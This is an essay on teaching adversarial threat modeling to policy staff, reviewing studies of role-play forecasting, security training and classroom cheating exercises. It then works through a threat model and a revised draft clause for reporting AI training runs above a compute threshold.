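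Shostack, who was in charge of Microsoft's threat modeling process at the time, reports in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that the advice to think like an attacker was "meaningless to many people," who were reluctant to admit this because experts made it sound so natural. Microsoft had its engineers start from their own software instead. They diagrammed how data moved through it, marked where data crossed between parts with different privileges, and checked each part against a fixed list of threats, such as tampering and impersonation. The method had to be simple because Shostack assumed that most of the engineers had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. He calls the method useful but gives no figures comparing it with the old advice.

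In a piece published by SAFECode (2017), a software industry group, a writer who had helped train developers similarly thought the most significant mistakes came from trying to make them "think like a hacker."

John Kelsey, a former consultant, defended the instruction in a comment on Shostack's post. In his experience, designers like their own systems and spend their time looking for reasons why attacks are impossible. He often found major problems just by asking a designer "why can't I do X?" two or three times. The designer often had all the information needed to find the attack but hadn't looked for it.

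Kelsey and Shostack disagree less than they seem to. Kelsey wants people to search for flaws in something they know well, which takes little insight into real attackers. The Brown University students did this when they looked for ways to abuse their discussion forum. Shostack objects to making people guess what strangers want and how they will behave, which experiments suggest people do badly.

### Imagining an opponent or playing one

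In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), Shostack supports his case with an anecdote, President Obama's remark that tribal divisions in Libya were greater than American analysts had expected. He argues that if professionals with a budget of billions can misjudge how people think, a software developer shouldn't have to try. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, have tested the general claim.

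*Role Thinking* (2011) asked people to predict the decisions in nine conflicts by considering how the other parties would see the situation. The 27 naval postgraduate students whom the paper counted as experts got 31% of 101 forecasts right, and 103 second-year students of organizational behavior got 33% of 107 right. Guessing would have given 28%. But when groups of novices played the people in the conflicts and dealt with one another in character, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

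*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives separate results for eight real conflicts. In one, from 1975, Syria was filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, and Iraq, which depended on the river, threatened to bomb the dam. Green disguised the names and had participants choose the most likely decision from a list. Some students and 23 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, simply made a prediction, while other students played roles. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, players received a brief description of their role and then read about the situation. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

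| Conflict | Guessing | Students predicting | Game theorists predicting | Students playing roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest by Dutch artists | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Pay dispute between a sports league's owners and players | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment dispute among a company's managers | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
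| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Water dispute between Iraq and Syria | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The figures come from 354 predictions by students, 101 by game theorists and 105 by role-playing groups. Game theorists with more than five years of experience did no better than newer ones, and those who spent longer on a forecast did no better than those who spent less time. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* likewise reports that 106 forecasts by experts were little better than 169 by novices. So Shostack's objection applies to experts as well as beginners.

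Before presenting the results to various audiences, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for novices playing roles. A policy office with the same expectations would wrongly choose game theorists over role-playing.

The advantage of role-playing seems real, since it did better in all eight conflicts. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) reported an even larger gap across five situations, with role players right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided experts in 16% of 172. But Green and Armstrong did much of this research, and the 2005 figures include their earlier data, so the results are not fully independent. Role players were also wrong about the artists' protest most of the time.

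Unlike the participants in these experiments, a policy writer modeling threats isn't given a list of possible outcomes that includes the right one. The conflicts also involved a few identifiable parties who dealt with one another directly, which is fairly close to an AI company facing an inspector but not to a hacker whom nobody has met. Most importantly for teaching, the experiments measured how accurate the forecasts were, not whether the players learned anything. They support role-playing as a way for an office to anticipate an opponent, but someone who has played a company once may be no better at predicting what the next company will do when working alone.

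Role-playing takes more people than asking one expert. Green's ten trial runs of the pay grievance used 50 students, or about five for each forecast. Armstrong also advises that players be somewhat similar to the people they represent, so a former company lawyer would probably play an AI company better than an intern.

### Two hours of training in New York

The most detailed field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. For *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues trained 25 of its 67 staff. The 25 attended a one-hour class. The instructor worked through an example about the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, and then the learners analyzed a fictional online business without help. Later, each learner spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job while an interviewer asked questions but introduced no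 new ideas.

The Center of Gravity method began as a military strategy. Learners state their objective, list everything they rely on to achieve it, and identify the one asset on which the rest depends. They work out what that asset needs to function, what would make each of those things fail, and who or what could cause the failure. Then they plan defenses. The exercise took just under 37 minutes on average.

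The 25 learners proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, about a third were new and nearly a third would improve existing defenses. Two of the organization's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they identified, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. One of the other nine plans consisted of telling colleagues to test a backup system and have "better" procedures. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 learners said they used ideas from the training in their daily work.

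Stevens and colleagues then used the organization's records to check what three of the new defenses did over 120 days.

| Defense that learners proposed | Result |
|---|---|
| An extra login step, tried on 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts |
| 1,331 monitoring sensors on machines that nobody had been watching | Identified 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
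| A 24-hour trial in which outside researchers looked for flaws | Found three unknown flaws in a public web server |

These are impressive results for two hours of training. They show that the defenses worked, but they don't necessarily show that the staff learned to think about attackers. An extra login step would have stopped the same hijackings if a manager had ordered it without the training. Still, no manager had, even though the organization followed the applicable security standards, so the exercise seems to have prompted people to act on things they could have known already.

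The study had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the method and how much from setting aside an hour to think about security. The learners were volunteers, and the leaders who graded the plans worked for the same organization, although they correctly rejected a fake plan that the researchers had planted. Immediately after training, learners were significantly more confident in their ability to identify threats, mitigate them and respond to incidents. After 30 days, only the increase in confidence about mitigating threats was still statistically significant.

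The main limitation for a policy office is that 18 of the 25 participants were technicians, such as network administrators and security engineers, and the group averaged almost 15 years of experience in information technology and security. None had used a threat modeling method before, but they knew the systems they were analyzing. Stevens and colleagues found no significant advantage for any job, level of education or amount of experience, but with so few people they could easily have missed a moderate one.

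The staff in supporting roles hint at what policy writers might do. Four of the six chose something like relationships, funding or policies as the asset everything depended on, while nearly all the technicians chose a security tool. Two people in leadership roles noticed that their work relied on personal trust between officials, which a change of government could destroy, and recommended putting the agreements into legislation. An administrative assistant with no technical job understood the implications of a shared drive that anyone could open.

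Someone using Center of Gravity to draft a regulation would have to add an analysis of motive, because the method treats all threats, from foreign hackers to poorly trained users, as if they had the same aim. Many of the New York plans dealt with accidents such as typing errors and power cuts. Like Shostack's four questions, the method could leave a policy writer prepared for confused companies but not for dishonest ones.

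### Telling students to cheat

In *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, Conti and Caroland describe a memorable classroom exercise in cheating. They named it after a test in *Star Trek* that cadets can't win unless, like Captain Kirk, they reprogram it. The 20 students in their government course on cyber warfare learned at short notice that they would have to write down the first 100 digits of pi from memory. After the students protested, the instructors said they expected everyone to cheat. Anyone they caught would fail, and the most creative cheat would win a prize.

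The instructors caught nobody. The winner made a false textbook cover that replaced some of the text with the digits, in the same font. Another student noticed that the instructors never handed out exam paper, so he wrote his answer in advance and turned it in. One student memorized the first ten digits and made up the rest, correctly assuming that nobody would check all 100.

The last two tricks would work on a careless regulator. A company that supplies its own paperwork can prepare a false record before the inspector arrives, and any company can falsify the part of a long report that nobody reads. In the discussion afterward, students learned more than the one way to cheat each had used, because they described their methods and proposed others, such as leaving answer sheets in the printer so that an instructor would hand them out as blank paper.

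Conti and Caroland's cheating exercise requires no engineering. Policy staff could try a version in which they file false returns under a draft rule while colleagues try to catch them. Conti and Caroland recommend stating clearly that the permission to cheat covers only this exercise. They considered leaving students to decide for themselves to cheat, but thought this would be unfair and that most would fail.

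The instructors admit they didn't try very hard to catch anyone, which makes the 100% success rate less impressive. They also didn't test the students before or after the exercise, so their claim that such exercises teach people to evaluate a system is only an impression, and the students may already have been good at cheating.

### Cards, handouts and hacking contests

Other courses ask students to think less deviously. *How David Eaves teaches Unit 6 (part 2)*, from Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age, describes a 75-minute class for public policy students that Eaves developed at Harvard and now teaches at University College London. The class uses the Security Cards, a University of Washington card set that describes attackers' motivations, resources and methods, and how attacks affect people.

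Eaves spends 10 minutes introducing threat modeling and 15 on a blackmail email he received from someone who knew only his name and an old password. For the next 40 minutes, students imagine that they run a large American city. They spend 15 of those minutes in groups, ranking the cards for motivations and methods by how likely each is to feature in an attack on the city's systems. The last 10 minutes cover what to do with the results, such as deciding which data the city should collect at all.

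The cards give beginners something to start from, which partly answers Shostack's objection. A student who would never have thought of revenge as a motive can pick it from the table. But ranking the cards by likelihood requires predicting other people's behavior, which Green's participants did about as well as chance. Eaves often uses Atlanta as the example because it suffered a major cyberattack, so students can compare their rankings with a real attack. One attack can't show whether a whole ranking is right, but it is more feedback than most such exercises provide. The class description reports no test of what students learned, and suggests ideally having a security expert comment on their work.

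The Freedom of the Press Foundation offers journalism students a shorter lesson of 40 to 45 minutes. After the bicycle example, students choose one piece of information that they or their newsroom want to keep private, fill in an EFF handout on protecting it, and share their answers. The stated goal is for students to be able to construct and document a threat model. That seems achievable for one secret and one newsroom, but the lesson plan includes no evidence that students reach it. The lesson also doesn't cover how to protect a rule from the people it applies to.

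A 13-week course at Tufts University put policy and computer science students on the same teams. Chow and Weinberg, in *Lessons from an Undergraduate Course in Cyber Security and Cyber Warfare*, report that in spring 2017 about half the class studied computer science, 40% studied international relations or political science, and the rest combined the two. Each team had at least one policy student and at least one student whose technical ability the instructor trusted. The teams entered a capture-the-flag contest, in which players find and exploit software flaws, and then wrote about what the flaws meant for policy. Students also wrote jargon-free memos of up to two pages for real decision-makers.

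This is close to how a good policy office would work, with one person finding the flaw and another working out its consequences. The risk is that the policy students mostly watch. Chow and Weinberg describe them as riding along, though they also found, to their surprise, that these students wanted more technical content. They list as results jobs in security and a $10,000 prize that two Tufts students won for an app to detect online influence operations. But students who choose a course on cyber warfare might have gotten those jobs anyway, and the app doesn't show whether the policy students learned to find weaknesses.

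*Building Cybersecurity Awareness Through an Introductory Course for Non-Technical Students* (Steffen, 2026) describes a semester-long course at Purdue University Fort Wayne. Students examine fraudulent emails, review their own password habits, analyze real security breaches and write a research paper. They don't change settings on their own computers, partly because they might not be able to change them back. Steffen observed that students became more comfortable talking about security and participated more in discussions, but says that formal assessment is still under way. Even if the assessment finds that the course works, it mainly teaches students to recognize attacks on themselves and their employers. They could become very good at spotting fraudulent emails without ever considering how a company would evade a licensing rule.

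### Grading a threat model

Measurements are lacking partly because teachers had no agreed way to score a threat model. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, developed two rubrics for a software engineering course at Purdue University. One grades how well students apply the threat list that Microsoft uses. Under this rubric, a beginner notes only that a source of threat may exist, while an advanced student names the specific attackers who could do harm.

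The other rubric grades systems thinking, or attention to how the parts of a system affect one another. Defending one part can weaken another, as with Anthropic's limit on how many employees see its unredacted risk reports.

In fall 2023 the instructor added a lecture on systems thinking. Joshi and colleagues scored five randomly chosen team projects from that semester and five from each of two earlier semesters on a scale from 0 to 3.

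| What the rubric grades | Fall 2021 | Spring 2023 | Fall 2023, with the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling different parts and threats apart | 1.60 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Seeing the system as a whole | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Understanding how parts affect one another | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Considering different points of view, including attackers' | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Average | 1.65 | 1.45 | 2.55 |

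The average rose a lot, but the lecture wasn't the only change. The fall 2023 students also had software that generated lists of threats, and their assignment asked explicitly about risks that arise when parts interact. Earlier students lost marks for not discussing these risks, even though their assignment hadn't asked about them. With only five projects per semester, one excellent or terrible project could also move an average score by more than half a point.

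The score most relevant to adversarial thinking, for considering different points of view, was no higher in fall 2023 than in fall 2021. So even if the lecture worked, it may have taught students more about systems than about opponents.

If the new questions in the assignment caused much of the improvement in this study, a policy office has a reason to have staff answer a standard question about cheating for every draft. The office could also adapt the study's rubric to grade policy proposals.

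### What changes when beginners have AI help?

The Purdue course let students use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the first and second of the three semesters. Joshi and colleagues didn't measure its effect. The spring 2023 teams could have used it but scored slightly lower on average than the 2021 teams, so access to a chatbot probably doesn't explain the later jump by itself. However, the models also improved during 2023.

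An instructor who grades a threat model today may be grading the student's work, an AI model's, or both. Policy staff can ask a model for ten ways to cheat on a draft rule and get a plausible list in seconds. Beginners no longer have to invent the attacks, which removes much of the difficulty Shostack complained about. They still have to judge which of the ten would work, and that is where people without technical training need the most help. Anthropic's engineers with no security background who got a working exploit overnight could test it by running it, but policy staff can't test a treaty loophole that way.

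A ready-made list may also discourage people from looking further. The Purdue instructor warned students that the threat-listing software was simplistic and that a team that relied on it would build an insecure system. Staff could guard against this by writing their own list before they see the software's. The office then gets both lists, and a manager can see whether the staff's lists improve over time.

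### Games for AI policy staff

Some people who work on AI policy already practice with role-playing games such as Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI. In 2024, researchers who run the game published patterns they had noticed over 43 sessions. Like most of the evidence on teaching, these are facilitators' observations, not tests of what players learned. Green's experiments give some reason to take the players' decisions seriously as forecasts, but he could compare his players' decisions with what really happened, which nobody can yet do for a game about future AI.

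In *Adversarial Thinking and Wargames*, Shostack doubts that short exercises teach people to think about opponents. After a professor at a military academy told him that adversarial thinking was at the core of its teaching, he considered why it might work there. Cadets choose a career in conflict, the academy selects among them, and they spend several years learning to see the world as a series of fights to win. Executives who spend an afternoon talking through an imaginary crisis in a tabletop exercise have none of that. He thinks such exercises don't really aim to teach adversarial thinking.

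He offers no data, and the New York results suggest that a couple of hours can change what people do at work, though perhaps not how they think. But he is probably right that a crisis exercise won't teach policy staff much about cheating if everyone in the room is on the same side. The organizers could secretly tell two players to break the agreement and give them a motive for doing so.

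## How would a policy writer write a threat model for one proposal?

Suppose a policy office wants officials to learn about the largest AI training runs in time to ask about safety tests. A lawyer in the office drafts one sentence:

> A developer that trains an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations shall report the run to the Agency within 30 days after training ends.

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. To get a sense of the scale, assume that an AI chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training uses 40% of this capacity. The run then takes

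10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. The chip speed, the 40% and the price are illustrative, as are all the figures for the imaginary companies below.

### What the real laws ask for

The closest American precedent is Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). In it, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report what training they were doing or planning, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

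The order also sought information from sources other than the developer. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had, and the department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. Officials could have compared these reports with the developers' own.

The department's draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), called for quarterly notices covering the next six months. Officials estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Under a June 2026 order, agencies must instead develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose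 their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

California and New York use the same number for a different purpose. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier model," but it doesn't require the developer to report the training run. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

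The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to include the amount of computation, although the state office in charge can ask for more information. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

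The European Union's rule is closer to the lawyer's sentence and has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching it and estimate their computation to within 30%, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The duty to notify also applies when a developer expects to cross the threshold, because companies have to reserve computing power in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

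Ansari found that the European and American rules both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

### A one-page template

The office can fill in this page for any rule:

1. What must be true if the rule works?
2. Who would gain from defeating it, and what money, people, time and access do they have?
3. What does each opponent gain by cheating, and what does it lose if caught?
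4. What general kind of evasion is open to each?
5. What would the rule detect as drafted?
6. What does the rule leave uncovered on purpose, and why?
7. Which answers does an engineer need to check?

For the reporting rule, the answer to the first question might be "The Agency learns of every training run above 10²⁶ operations in its jurisdiction before anyone uses the model." The lawyer's sentence doesn't guarantee this even if everyone is honest, because a company could start using a model on the day training ends and report it 29 days later.

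The next table answers questions 2 to 5 for three opponents.

| | Firm near the threshold | Leading firm | State-backed laboratory abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Avoid paperwork | Hide a run from rivals | Build a powerful model in secret |
| Money | $300 million in annual revenue | $10 billion in annual revenue | Several billion dollars from its government |
| People | A lawyer and five engineers | 200 employees who know about the run | Hundreds of vetted staff |
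| Time | A few weeks before the report is due | Six months until release | Years |
| Access | Its own training records, on rented chips | Its own records and 100,000 chips in its own data centers | Data centers at home, and perhaps chips rented abroad |
| Gain from cheating | $100,000 | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Loss if caught | Some bad publicity, as the draft sets no penalty | The same | Almost nothing |
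| Kind of evasion | Choosing the lowest estimate it can defend | Leaving the run out, or calling it something else | Staying outside the law's reach, or renting through another company |
| What the draft would detect | Nothing, unless an employee speaks up | Nothing, unless an employee speaks up | Nothing |

The firm near the threshold has the weakest motive. If ten companies split the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year equally, each would spend 500 hours, or $100,000 at $200 an hour. A $1 million fine would deter the firm if it expected more than a 9% chance of getting caught ($0.1 million / $1.1 million). But California couldn't impose SB 53's fine on this firm, because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The firm would also have a stronger motive to avoid reporting if a report triggered other duties, such as outside testing.

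This firm may be able to avoid reporting without lying. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. The Commerce Department's draft, as printed in the Federal Register (2024), counts this step as two operations, but neither SB 53's definition nor the lawyer's sentence includes such a rule. A firm that counted the step as one operation would record a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations as 8 × 10²⁵ and report nothing.

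The leading firm's $200 million gain from cheating comes from keeping the run secret, since a rival that learned of it might guess the release date or copy the strategy. The firm could lose much of that advantage if the Agency published its report, but very little if the Agency kept it confidential. A promise of confidentiality might therefore reduce the gain from cheating to $20 million, which would represent the remaining risk of a leak. Making that promise could be much easier than finding a penalty large enough to outweigh $200 million.

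The foreign laboratory can draw on resources like those in RAND's upper tiers, but it hardly needs them, because it can ignore the law as long as it trains the model on its own government's computers.

### What the threshold misses when nobody cheats

A developer can also produce a model as capable as a reportable one without a reportable training run. Ansari mentions distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one), fine-tuning (training an existing model further), and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. A company may do any of these for ordinary business reasons, so a penalty for false reports wouldn't help.

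Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe improvements that come from outside the model. Users can let the model do more computation for each answer, connect it to tools and other software, or combine it with restricted assets such as classified data. In one example they cite, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. The extra computation happened when people used the model, so it wouldn't count toward a training threshold. Goemans and colleagues would keep rules based on a model's capabilities but add others for companies, cloud services and the systems built around models.

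For question 6, the office has to decide which of these gaps to accept:

- **Fine-tuning:** Cover it. SB 53 already adds later training to the original total, and the office can copy that.
- **Distillation:** Leave it out. Adding the stronger model's computation to the total could make thousands of small models reportable, and the Agency should already know about the stronger model if a domestic company trained it. This reason fails if the stronger model is foreign.
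- **Computation during use, and outside tools:** Leave them to another rule, because they can change every week without any new training.
- **Training abroad on a foreign government's computers:** Leave it to intelligence agencies, export controls and treaties, because the Agency can't inspect or fine anyone there.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in two years, and many companies well behind the leaders would cross 10²⁶ and have to report. Meanwhile, better methods would let some developers stay below the threshold while building the kind of dangerous models the rule was written to catch.

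The 2023 order dealt with this by telling the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 while narrowing the bill to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law instead requires annual recommendations, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions. According to AGORA's text, the officials who write these recommendations must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is a good question to ask about any threshold.

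For question 7, the office would send an engineer a short list:

- Does the counting rule match how companies measure training?
- How accurately can anyone convert chip-hours into operations? If training uses between 30% and 50% of a chip's capacity, 69 million chip-hours could mean anything from 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. A cloud bill could expose a missing run but couldn't settle a dispute about one close to the threshold.
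- Can an auditor tell training from other work in a company's own data center? The hidden run would take up only about 8% of the leading firm's 876 million chip-hours a year, so the firm could try to pass it off as serving customers. A power meter alone wouldn't settle this.

### The clause after the exercise

The office might then replace the lawyer's sentence with this:

> 1. This section is meant to expose any developer in the Agency's jurisdiction that conceals a training run or understates its size, including one that owns its computers. It is not meant to expose foreign governments that train models abroad.
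> 2. A developer shall notify the Agency at least 30 days before starting a training run that it expects to exceed 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or within 7 days of learning that a run will exceed that figure. It shall report the total before anyone uses the model. The total includes later training of the same model and work at other sites. A multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations.
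> 3. Each quarter, companies that rent out computing power shall report directly to the Agency every customer that used more than 1 million chip-hours. If a developer owns its computers, an auditor chosen by the Agency shall check how it used them during one month of each quarter, which the Agency shall pick at random after the quarter ends.
> 4. The Agency shall keep these reports confidential.
> 5. A developer that conceals or knowingly understates a run shall pay up to $5 million or 2% of the annual revenue of the developer and its affiliates, whichever is greater. A good-faith estimate within 30% of the true total is not a violation.
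> 6. By March 1, 2028, and every year after, the Agency shall publish a review of the thresholds in this section. It may change them by regulation.

The first paragraph names the opponent. Legislators who find this too blunt for a statute could name the opponent in the explanatory notes instead, but they should do it somewhere so that nobody later mistakes the rule for a defense against foreign governments.

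The lower figure in paragraph 2 allows for honest error. An estimate that is 30% too low would put a run of 10²⁶ operations at 7 × 10²⁵, which still requires a notice. A firm that wanted to hide such a run would have to understate it by half, which is much harder to explain as a mistake.

Paragraph 3 provides evidence from outside the developer's control. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count customers' chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at customers' data or code. The limit of 1 million chip-hours is low because a customer could divide a run among several suppliers, and the Agency would need to add up the pieces. The low limit would also cover many customers who aren't training large models, since 1 million chip-hours costs only $2 million at the assumed price.

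The random audits are aimed at the leading firm, which has no supplier to report it. To finish the hidden run in one month, the firm would need about 95,000 of its 100,000 chips, so suppose it spreads the run over three months. If an auditor recognized the run in half of the months that included it, the firm would have a 44% to 50% chance of being caught, depending on the starting date. The maximum fine would be $200 million. If reports were confidential and the firm stood to gain $20 million, it would break even at a 9% chance of detection (20 / 220), so the clause should deter it. But if the firm expected the Agency to leak the report, the gain would return to $200 million and the break-even point would rise to 50%, so it might cheat.

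For the firm near the threshold, the maximum fine is $6 million (2% of its revenue), so the break-even point is about 1.6% (0.1 / 6.1). The office can be fairly confident about this opponent because cloud companies would report its chip-hours even if it filed nothing.

### What the revision costs

At $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours in the Commerce Department's estimate would cost about $1 million a year. If ten companies owned their computers and each quarterly audit cost $250,000, the audits would add $10 million. Fifteen officials to compare the reports might cost another $3 million. The total of about $14 million is roughly a tenth of the price of one reportable run, but it recurs every year, and the Agency gains nothing from the reports if it loses the staff who read them.

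The Agency would also hold a list of who is training which models and when. Rivals and foreign spies would want that list, so it needs its own threat model.

Politics may be the larger obstacle. The Assembly analysis lists independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the provisions legislators removed as they narrowed SB 53. If the office can't get audits into law, it should revise the first paragraph of the clause to say that the rule no longer covers developers that own their computers. A state office could also lose any penalty that depends on a state AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft federal bill that would override such laws for three years.

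Even audits may come too late. An auditor who finds a hidden run after the quarter ends can help punish the company, but the model may already be in use. The proposal therefore relies mainly on the threat of punishment to deter companies, and that threat won't stop a company that expects to go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds.

The revised clause would do little to detect the laboratory abroad. A cloud company's report could reveal the laboratory if it rented chips in the Agency's jurisdiction under its own name, but it could rent them through a company that looks unconnected. If it trains the model in its own country, the revised clause would detect no more than the lawyer's original sentence.
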